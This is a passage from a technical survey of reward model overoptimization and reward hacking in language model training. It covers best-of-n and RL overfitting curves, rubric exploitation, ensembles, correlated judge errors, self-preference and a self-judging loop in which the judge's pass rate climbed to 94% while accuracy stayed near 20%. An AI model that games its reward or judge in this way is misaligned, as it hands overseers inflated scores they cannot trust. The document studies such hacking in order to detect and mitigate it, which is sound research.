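where a sets how steeply the true score climbs and b how strongly the curve bends down. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

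The coefficients in these examples are invented. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the slope a − 2bd reaches zero at d = 2.5. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.3, the slope a − b − b ln d reaches zero when ln d is about 2.33, so the peak is near d = 10.3.

| | On the way up | Peak | Past the peak | Gain all lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: d | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Best-of-n: true gain | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0 |
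| Reinforcement learning: d | 5 | 10.3 | 20 | 28 |
| Reinforcement learning: true gain | 2.59 | 3.09 | 2.03 | 0 |

Past the peak, the proxy score usually keeps rising while the true score falls. Beyond d = 28, the reinforcement learning policy in this example is worse than the model it started from. But the curve is fairly flat near the peak, so stopping at d = 8 still gives a gain of 3.01, less than 0.1 below the peak, with a divergence of 64 nats instead of 106.

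Best-of-n also can't easily move far from the starting model. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak in the example comes at about 1,400 answers per prompt, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. It also uses much more divergence to achieve the same improvement, so knowing a safe KL limit for one method doesn't help much in setting one for the other.

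The large reward model was correct by definition, so these curves leave out the error that can arise when human labels fail to reflect what people want.

### DPO, larger policies and rubrics

DPO can overfit in the same way, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same margin. As they weakened the KL penalty, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

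The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, overfitted less. With DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the accuracy on preference pairs were only weakly related to the win rate, so a team can't use them to choose a checkpoint.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overfitted almost immediately, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, overfitted least. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so this is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that policies overfit less to larger reward models.

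A larger policy doesn't seem to reduce overfitting when the evaluator is a separate model. Gao and colleagues' policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* extends the comparison to policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on medical questions against a weak judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger judges checked the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. The panel unanimously rejected about 39% of them at first, and by the end that share had risen by about 25 percentage points for all three sizes.

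In this kind of training, a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model being trained on a separate test. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

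Constant leniency in a judge can't explain this pattern, because it would shift the judge's curve without changing its direction. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors could have changed as the policy changed. But the policy's answers had also become more like templates, which supports their reading that the policy was exploiting the rubric.

### Signs during training

The clearest sign of overfitting is a proxy score that keeps rising after a second measure has levelled off. The second measure should have as little as possible in common with the first. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) graded their policies with two evaluators. One was a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward models that guided training. The other was PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data. PaLM 2's win rates revealed more overfitting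 than the large reward model's scores did.

A second sign of overfitting is growing disagreement between reward models during training, which takes very little work to check. Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank the policy's answers at intervals, and their rankings became less alike as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty.

Simple text statistics can also help detect overfitting. In the same experiments, summaries doubled in length. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, but both the preferred and rejected summaries in the preference data were much shorter than the trained policy's. In a chat task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% in the policy's output. When the policy's answers move well outside the range of both the preferred and rejected examples, the reward model is scoring text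 unlike anything it has learned to compare.

Answers can also get shorter. Policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of error. In the rubric experiments, as already noted, accuracy fell, and it did so as answers made more factual claims, so a team should check a sample of claims as well as the word count.

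Controlling for length does not eliminate overfitting, because length is only one of the features a policy can exploit. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO and still saw the win rate rise and then fall, possibly more sharply than without it.

A policy that loses variety often also repeats phrases. If a rubric rewards being "well-organized", a policy may satisfy it by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, regardless of the content. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that late in ordinary training their policy's answers had low entropy, meaning the next token was nearly always predictable. A team can track entropy along with the share of answers that begin with the same few words. Falling entropy alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because useful training also makes a policy's answers more predictable.

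Researchers can study these signs more easily when they know in advance what the policy will exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge. This lets them identify when exploitation starts and test whether an AI agent can find that point from the training logs.

### Penalties on distance and on sharp gradients

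A KL penalty limits how strongly training can act on an error. In the earlier example, the judge overrated one kind of answer by 0.2 points, which multiplied that answer's odds by about 7.4 per round when β was 0.1. The factor is e^(error/β), so it rises to about 55 when β is 0.05 and about 22,000 when β is 0.02. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact expression for the resulting loss in true score, which depends on the error through this exponential.

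Their work also suggests a way to forecast results without training. The team samples answers from the starting policy, obtains a proxy score and a true score for each, and averages the true scores, weighting each by e^(proxy score/β). Repeating this for several values of β estimates how well the best possible policy would do at each one. The estimates usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt but took longer at small β. Rare errors also matter most at small β, and 1,000 samples have a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 0.1% of answers.

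The evidence on whether the penalty improves results is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did not raise the true score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early, though they warned that this could depend on their training settings. Two later experiments by Ackermann and colleagues on school maths show how much the evaluator matters. One rewarded answers that matched an answer key, and the other used a small language model as the judge. Both also tested gradient regularisation, a different kind of penalty.

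| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Answer key, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the policies were trained against the answer key, the KL penalty didn't help, and it lowered the smaller policy's score by eight points. Training against the judge produced a useful model with the penalty but ruined the model without it. The judge always had the correct answer in its prompt, so even a judge with an answer key can be a poor evaluator if the policy finds a way to confuse it.

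Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients, which occur where small changes in the policy's weights change the reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a wrong answer with particular formatting scores highly and a nearly identical one does not. Their method calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and calculates it again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients is used to move the weights towards regions where the reward changes less sharply.

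A policy with 3 billion parameters reached a win rate of 59.2% on general instructions with this method, against 52.8% with a KL penalty. The gains at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were under two percentage points. The method made each training step only about 1% longer in one set of maths runs, where a weight update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60 but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

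That makes it worth trying, but the largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters. The theory also assumes that similar answers deserve similar rewards, which is doubtful in maths, where one wrong digit can make an answer wrong. With the strongest of three reward models, resetting the reference model worked slightly better.

### Stopping early and varying the criteria

Early stopping doesn't make training more expensive, and because the curve is flat near its peak, a team loses little by stopping somewhat too soon. But the team needs a second measure to find the peak, because the proxy score doesn't show where it is. In all four main runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the proxy score was highest at or very near the final checkpoint. One policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, and had lost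 a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The same paper proposes a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculates how probable those answers would be without it. The rubric makes a large difference to this probability early in training, but the difference shrinks as the policy learns to write that way unprompted. When it stops shrinking, the policy has probably stopped improving. In each of the four runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and the correlations between the two were 0.91 to 0.97. Each configuration had only one training run, so the signal is better used to prompt a proper check than to replace one. A held-out test set with an answer key is safer where the task allows it.

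Another option is to keep changing the evaluator during training. Rubric dropout removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at every training step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt so that their scores remain comparable. It takes one line of code and no extra calls to the judge. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, it raised the average score Claude gave over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to as much as 30.1% on medical questions, and from 50.4% to as much as 57.4% on science questions.

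Dropout barely changed the peak scores, however. On science questions, the best score was 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with half the criteria removed, and the policy trained with dropout still fell 16 points after its peak. Dropout would therefore mainly help teams that can't stop training at the right moment, by reducing how much performance they lose.

Repeated criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If two criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and improved the results further. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. A team could combine this with dropout.

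### More preference data and softer labels

Training a reward model on more comparisons makes it harder to exploit, but the returns diminish quickly. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Above that number, adding new data helped, but training on the same data four times did not.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the returns over a much wider range. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The highest achievable true score grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons improves the score by nearly a quarter more than going from 30,000 to 300,000. The pattern held, with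 a slightly looser fit, when they changed a third of the labels at random to imitate annotator disagreement.

In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly √(min(ln M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. With too little data, raising K only gives the policy more room to overfit, and with a small K, extra data doesn't help. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3 nats. That figure applies to selecting or reweighting samples from a fixed policy, which is what they tested. Reinforcement learning would need a larger increase.

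How evenly the comparisons cover the options matters as well as how many there are. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a single rare comparison can mislead a reward model. Suppose option 1 has a true reward of 1, while options 2 and 3 have 0. The data compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the preference formula, option 3 has a 27% chance of winning its one comparison. If it wins, the loss keeps shrinking as option 3's score rises, so training pushes that score up without limit. The policy then learns to choose option 3.

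One remedy changes the labels during training. After each pass through the data, it moves every label from 0 or 1 towards the probability that the reward model currently predicts. For pairs that appear often, the model has learned roughly the right probability, so the labels settle there. A pair that appears once has hardly affected the model, so its label moves towards 0.5 and stops influencing training.

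In experiments, smoothing produced better reward models than ordinary training. It should also add little computation, because training already calculates the predictions it uses. But it only removes the influence of rare, noisy labels. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, the model will learn that preference from thousands of pairs, and smoothing will not remove it.

### Why an ensemble can fail as one

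An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining five models: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. An invented example shows how they differ:

| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
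|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Answer Y | 4.5 from every model | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

One faulty model is enough to put X first under the average, while the two cautious rules prefer Y.

As in Gao and colleagues' set-up, a large reward model supplied the true score. With best-of-n selection, ensembles raised the final true score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overfitting, but the cautious rules for combining them did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. The ensemble requires training five reward models and running all five on every answer.

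These five models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, differing only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether deeper differences help by pretraining five models from scratch and fine-tuning each one five times. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them selected the answers, the models that shared its pretraining scored those answers higher than the others did, because that pretraining had left them with some of the same mistakes.

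In best-of-n selection for summaries, a single reward model achieved a win rate of 85.3%. An ensemble of reward models built from one pretrained model achieved 87.3%. An ensemble built from five separately pretrained models achieved 90%, but few teams can afford to pretrain five models for that gain.

Even that ensemble failed to prevent the lists and the doubled summaries, because every member rewarded them. The members were pretrained on samples from the same body of text and learned from the same human comparisons. Small differences between them lead to disagreement on outputs close to their training data, but on outputs far from it they may all extend the same trend, such as "longer is better", and agree on a wrong judgment.

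Adding models to an ensemble can't remove an error they all share. Suppose every model scores lists 0.5 points too high and also has an independent error of typically 0.5 points. Averaging five models reduces the independent error to about 0.22, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.05, but the ensemble still scores lists 0.5 points too high. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the general result that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that would result from training on the members' average score, including any bias they share. Subtracting the variance among the models' scores doesn't help either, because it lowers the ensemble's score only when the models' scores differ.

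## Measuring how many errors a judge shares with the model

The most dangerous errors that evaluators share are the ones the policy also makes. Before training starts, a team can measure how much a judge's errors overlap with the policy's, but not from the judge's overall accuracy alone.

Suppose a policy answers 100 true-or-false questions and gets 70 right. Two judges answer the same questions and get 80 right each. Each judge accepts the policy's answer whenever it matches the judge's own. Judge A makes 6 of its 20 mistakes on the 30 questions the policy got wrong, as chance would predict, while Judge B makes 18 of its 20 mistakes on those questions.

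| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 70) | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 30) | 6 | 18 |
| Correct verdicts (out of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 90% | 79% |

Filtering with judge A raises accuracy from 70% to 90%, while filtering with judge B raises it only to 79%. Judge B is nearly perfect on the answers the policy got right, but the policy has little to learn from those. On the answers the policy got wrong, judge A is correct 80% of the time and judge B only 40%.

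### Measures for a single pair

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If each picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 such questions and found that pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On a harder test with up to ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models even after the researchers accounted for those two factors.

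They then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A policy that became more accurate than such a judge would lose reward for some of its right answers.

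This measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong. It is also useless on true-or-false questions, because two wrong answers always match.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled an answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a and b, and every question has m options,

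chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (m − 1).

For the policy and either judge above, the agreement expected by chance is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Judge A agrees with the policy on 62 of the 100 questions, so its CAPA is 0. Judge B agrees on 86, so its CAPA is (0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.63.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity between judges and models separately, by calculating CAPA on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because good models tend to resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. One large Qwen judge marked 71%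 of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions.

When a small model labelled training data for a larger one, the larger model also improved more if the two were less similar. Across 12 such pairings and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy. The experiment had no repeated rounds, and it doesn't prove that similarity caused the smaller gains. To show that, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

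### Accuracy and independence can trade off

The correlation between two models' errors is the third common measure. It is 0 for judge A and the policy, and 0.65 for judge B and the policy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to split shared errors into two parts. If two models accept shares p and q of all false claims, and r is the correlation between these errors, then

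share that both accept = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

If the policy accepts 20% of false claims and a judge accepts 10%, both would accept 2% of false claims if their errors were independent, and 5.6% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. A less accurate judge that accepts 20% of false claims, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the policy's, would also share 5.6% with it. A team that compared the judges on accuracy alone or on independence alone would prefer one of them, even though both would let through the same number of shared errors.

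Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on claims from five datasets. They took verdicts from the models' text output and from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When they set both methods to accept claims equally often, two models' outputs both accepted 13.3% of false claims, and two probes both accepted 9.1%. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors.

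Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, this share was slightly higher across families. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether both models came from the same family.

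Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges from another family gave the largest gains. Their judges checked answers that other models had written, whereas Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, where errors may be less correlated. A judge from another family is still a sensible first candidate, but a team should measure how many errors it shares with the policy before relying on it.

### How many judges a panel is worth

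If k judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of r, the panel carries roughly as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. The result is k when r is 0, and 1 when r is 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common label among 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

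9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.13 ≈ 2.2 judges.

Five judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.391 would be equivalent to 1.95 independent judges, and no number of such judges could be equivalent to more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More complex vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to correlated errors. About one in eleven unanimous verdicts was wrong. But people disagreed about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be defensible readings.

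The formula can't show how often all the judges fail at once, because pairwise correlations don't determine that. For example, three judges could each be wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two of them, in at least two ways. In the first, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is wrong on each of the rest, with each judge being the wrong one equally often. In the second, all three are right on a quarter of the questions and exactly two are wrong on each of the rest, with each pair being wrong equally often. The formula gives three effective judges in both cases, even though all three fail together on 25% of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

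Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that language models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. All 67 models in the study were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few to estimate the size of the difference precisely, but a team with a labelled test set can count such failures directly instead of relying on a statistical model.

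### Judges built in different ways

A judge with a different design might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and report a probability for each without writing any text. The paper compared them with inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that explain their verdicts. Every judge marked the same 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, all of which humans had also rated.

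The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded criteria and checked how the three language models had marked the same items. The language models gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time, against 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. They gave the same wrong verdict as the Decider 86.5% of the time, against an expected 47.9%. The expected rates are based on how often each language model gave that wrong verdict on other items with the same criterion and human rating, so a general tendency to mark harshly can't explain the difference.

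Confident errors matter because many teams let a cheap judge mark everything and send only its uncertain verdicts to a better judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this setup and found that it saved money. But when the better judge was one of the inexpensive language models, the setup gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the cut-off for uncertainty chosen using the human ratings.

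Some of these verdicts may not be clear mistakes. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. If so, adding those conventions to the instructions might correct all the judges at once, which switching to a different judge would not do.

### Do hard questions explain the overlap?

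Hard questions make every model more likely to fail, whether or not the models share a particular flaw. For example, two models might each get 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, with independent errors within each group. If half the questions are easy, each model is wrong 30% of the time. Both are wrong on 13% of the questions, the average of 1% and 25%, compared with the 9% expected if their errors were independent overall. Difficulty alone therefore produces a correlation of 0.19 between their errors.

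*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, an August 2026 working paper by Zinner, argues that question difficulty accounts for most of the overlap in errors. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA was 0.498. Zinner then used a standard method from educational testing to estimate how hard each question was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones. After adjusting for these estimates, the median correlation between errors was −0.018. CAPA and this correlation are different measures, so the gap between them doesn't exactly measure the effect of difficulty. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models in this dataset shared enough questions to compare. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

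Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reached a similar result with the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Adjusting for question difficulty greatly reduced the correlations and made some slightly negative. But Jo and colleagues also found a serious problem with the adjustment, which estimates difficulty from the models' own failures. If nearly every model says that the average speed is 45 km/h, the method treats the question as hard, and the shared mistake disappears from the results.

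They demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models on their own, which made the models' errors look almost unrelated. The correlations reappeared when the researchers added models from other companies, because those models got some of the supposedly hard questions right. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement. On the leaderboard of mostly open models, they still found two clusters that matched the models' origins better than their subject strengths, and concluded that some of the overlap there was real. They could not tell whether any of the overlap on the other leaderboard was real.

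One way to avoid the problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators, which explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer scale. This adjustment could be too weak, because the questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

Difficulty alone should make models' errors larger without pushing them all the same way, so errors in the same direction suggest another shared cause. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a 2026 study of numerical estimates, 15 models tended to err in the same direction on each quantity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.60 to 0.69 on the measures least affected by extreme values. Misleading questions could have been the main cause, but faulty answer keys were not.

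The objection does show that high raw agreement doesn't prove that two models learned the same falsehood, or that a judge from another company would do better. If a question is simply hard, another judge of similar ability will probably fail on it too, and the team needs a program or an expert to check the answer. But the rate at which a judge accepts this policy's wrong answers still matters, because training rewards those answers regardless of why the judge accepted them. Kohli's comparison between the panel and its best member also remains valid, since it doesn't depend on why the judges were wrong.

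### Self-preference

A judge can favour an answer because it is written in the judge's own style, or accept a wrong answer because the judge has learned the same falsehood as the model. The two errors can look alike in a table of scores, but they need different remedies. Better instructions or a change of format may reduce the judge's preference for its own style, but they won't correct something it has learned wrongly, such as how to calculate an average speed.

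In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models tested on summaries could recognise their own writing and tended to prefer it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early measurements of this kind for not separating bias from quality, since a model that writes better summaries than its rival is right to prefer its own.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to control for quality when measuring how much models favor their own answers. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored the answers out of 10. Answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equally good. Each of the twenty then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Self-preference was measured as the rate at which a model chose its own answer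 both times, minus the rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to recognise much better ones predicted how fairly it judged. One version of DeepSeek-V3 was almost neutral and a later one strongly favoured its own answers, so a team can't assume a new version of a judge behaves like the old one.

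Four of the models that favoured themselves did so less when they had to compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The average reduction was 31.5%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict didn't reliably reduce the bias.

Yang, Hu and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences for a style, but it seems unable to do so. It treats either answer in a pair as the designated one, so it is about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers. But a judge that prefers short answers from any model, and writes short answers itself, would still appear to favour itself. The equal scores also depend on two judges that may have blind spots of their own.

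*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight judges on medical questions and found that all of them favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 positions higher out of eight than the other judges did. This comparison can't show whether a judge favours its own answers for their style or because it shares their errors. A judge that has learned a false medical claim will rank its own answer highly because it will also grade that claim as correct.

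In a self-improvement loop, a judge's bonus for the policy's writing cancels out when the policy wrote both answers in a preference pair. The bonus can still distort pairs that mix answers from different models, as well as comparisons between the trained policy and outside models. Preference leakage, a judge's bias towards models related to it, for example through training data, can also distort those comparisons. A false belief that the judge shares with the policy doesn't cancel out, because it leads the judge to favour the wrong answer over the right one even when the same model wrote both.

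### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors that a team could detect without labels. They give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error, whichever claim is true.

The check fails when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A policy and a judge that wrongly accept "the average speed is 45 km/h" and reject "the average speed is not 45 km/h" are consistent. The check therefore works worst on firmly learned mistakes, the ones a loop is most likely to reinforce. It caught 71–98% of the shared errors in text outputs, but largely because the models tended to accept any claim. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, it caught 30–78%. With probes, it caught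 only 5–39% on three of the four datasets.

They also trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that both models accepted. Within a dataset it had trained on, the detector ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On new datasets this fell to about 65%, and for some pairs of models the detector did worse than guessing. Such a detector could help a team decide which answers to check by hand first, but a low score is not evidence that an answer is right.

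### Auditing a judge before training

An audit needs a few hundred of the policy's own wrong answers and an anchor that can identify them.

1. **Collect the answers.** Sample prompts from the planned training set and generate answers with the settings that training will use. If the policy is right 70% of the time, 700 answers will contain about 210 wrong ones. That is enough to measure a false-positive rate of 20% to within about 5 or 6 points. Multiple-choice versions are a poor substitute for open questions. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions in free-response form instead, every model in the pool failed on 12.7% of them.

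2. **Run the judge exactly as the loop will.** Record the shares of right and wrong answers that it accepts. The ratio between them, which determines how much filtering helps, is 4 for judge A and about 1.6 for judge B. If the judge compares answers instead of scoring them, give it pairs with one right and one wrong answer to the same question and count how often it picks the wrong one.

3. **Sort the wrong answers by type of error.** Look for types that the judge nearly always accepts. If it accepts all ten examples of a type, its true acceptance rate for that type is probably above 74%. The team should cover such errors with a program or human checks, or leave the affected prompts out of training.

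4. **Compare with another model's errors.** Have a different model of similar accuracy answer the same questions, and give its wrong answers to the judge. If the judge accepts 40% of the policy's errors and 15% of the other model's on questions that both got wrong, difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason. If it accepts 40% of both, the judge may be too lenient or the questions too hard for it.

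5. **Separate style from belief.** Have an unrelated model rewrite the accepted wrong answers in a different style without correcting them, and check that the errors are still there. If the judge now rejects them, it was probably responding to style. If it still accepts them, and also rejects corrected versions in the policy's original wording, it probably makes the same mistake as the policy.

6. **Compare candidate judges on the same answers.** Prefer the judge that lets through the fewest wrong answers while accepting enough right ones to train on. Use a panel only if it beats its best member. Count the wrong answers that every member accepts. If all the judges accept 12 out of 200 wrong answers, at least 6% of the policy's errors will get through however the team combines the votes.

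## What happens when a model is trained against a judge with its own blind spots

An audit before training measures how many of the policy's wrong answers the judge accepts. Training then makes accepted answers more common, including wrong ones, so the judge's false-positive rate can climb well above its starting value. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tracked this in a loop where one model was both policy and judge.

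### A self-judging loop with a hidden answer key

Zhou's main experiment used the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. Each round had three steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a pass.
3. DPO trained the model to prefer an answer that had passed over one that had failed on the same question.

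Zhou turned off the model's usual reasoning and had it return only a final answer and a brief trace of its working. This was meant to give the judge plenty of wrong answers to accept or reject, while keeping the task the same. The model's accuracy fell to about 21% on problems that it can mostly solve when it reasons.

A program measured the true score by comparing the model's answers to 1,319 separate test questions with the published solutions. Zhou calls this a hidden anchor. The solutions were never used in prompts or training, so the loop could not adapt to them.

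Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. Anyone relying on the judge would have reported that the model solved 94% of the problems, when it solved about 20%. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed around 0.9 and accuracy hardly changed.

### The arithmetic of the gap

The gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on three numbers: the accuracy a, the judge's false-positive rate f, and its false-negative rate m (the share of right answers that it rejects). The judge passes most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones:

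pass rate = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f.

Subtracting the accuracy leaves

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m.

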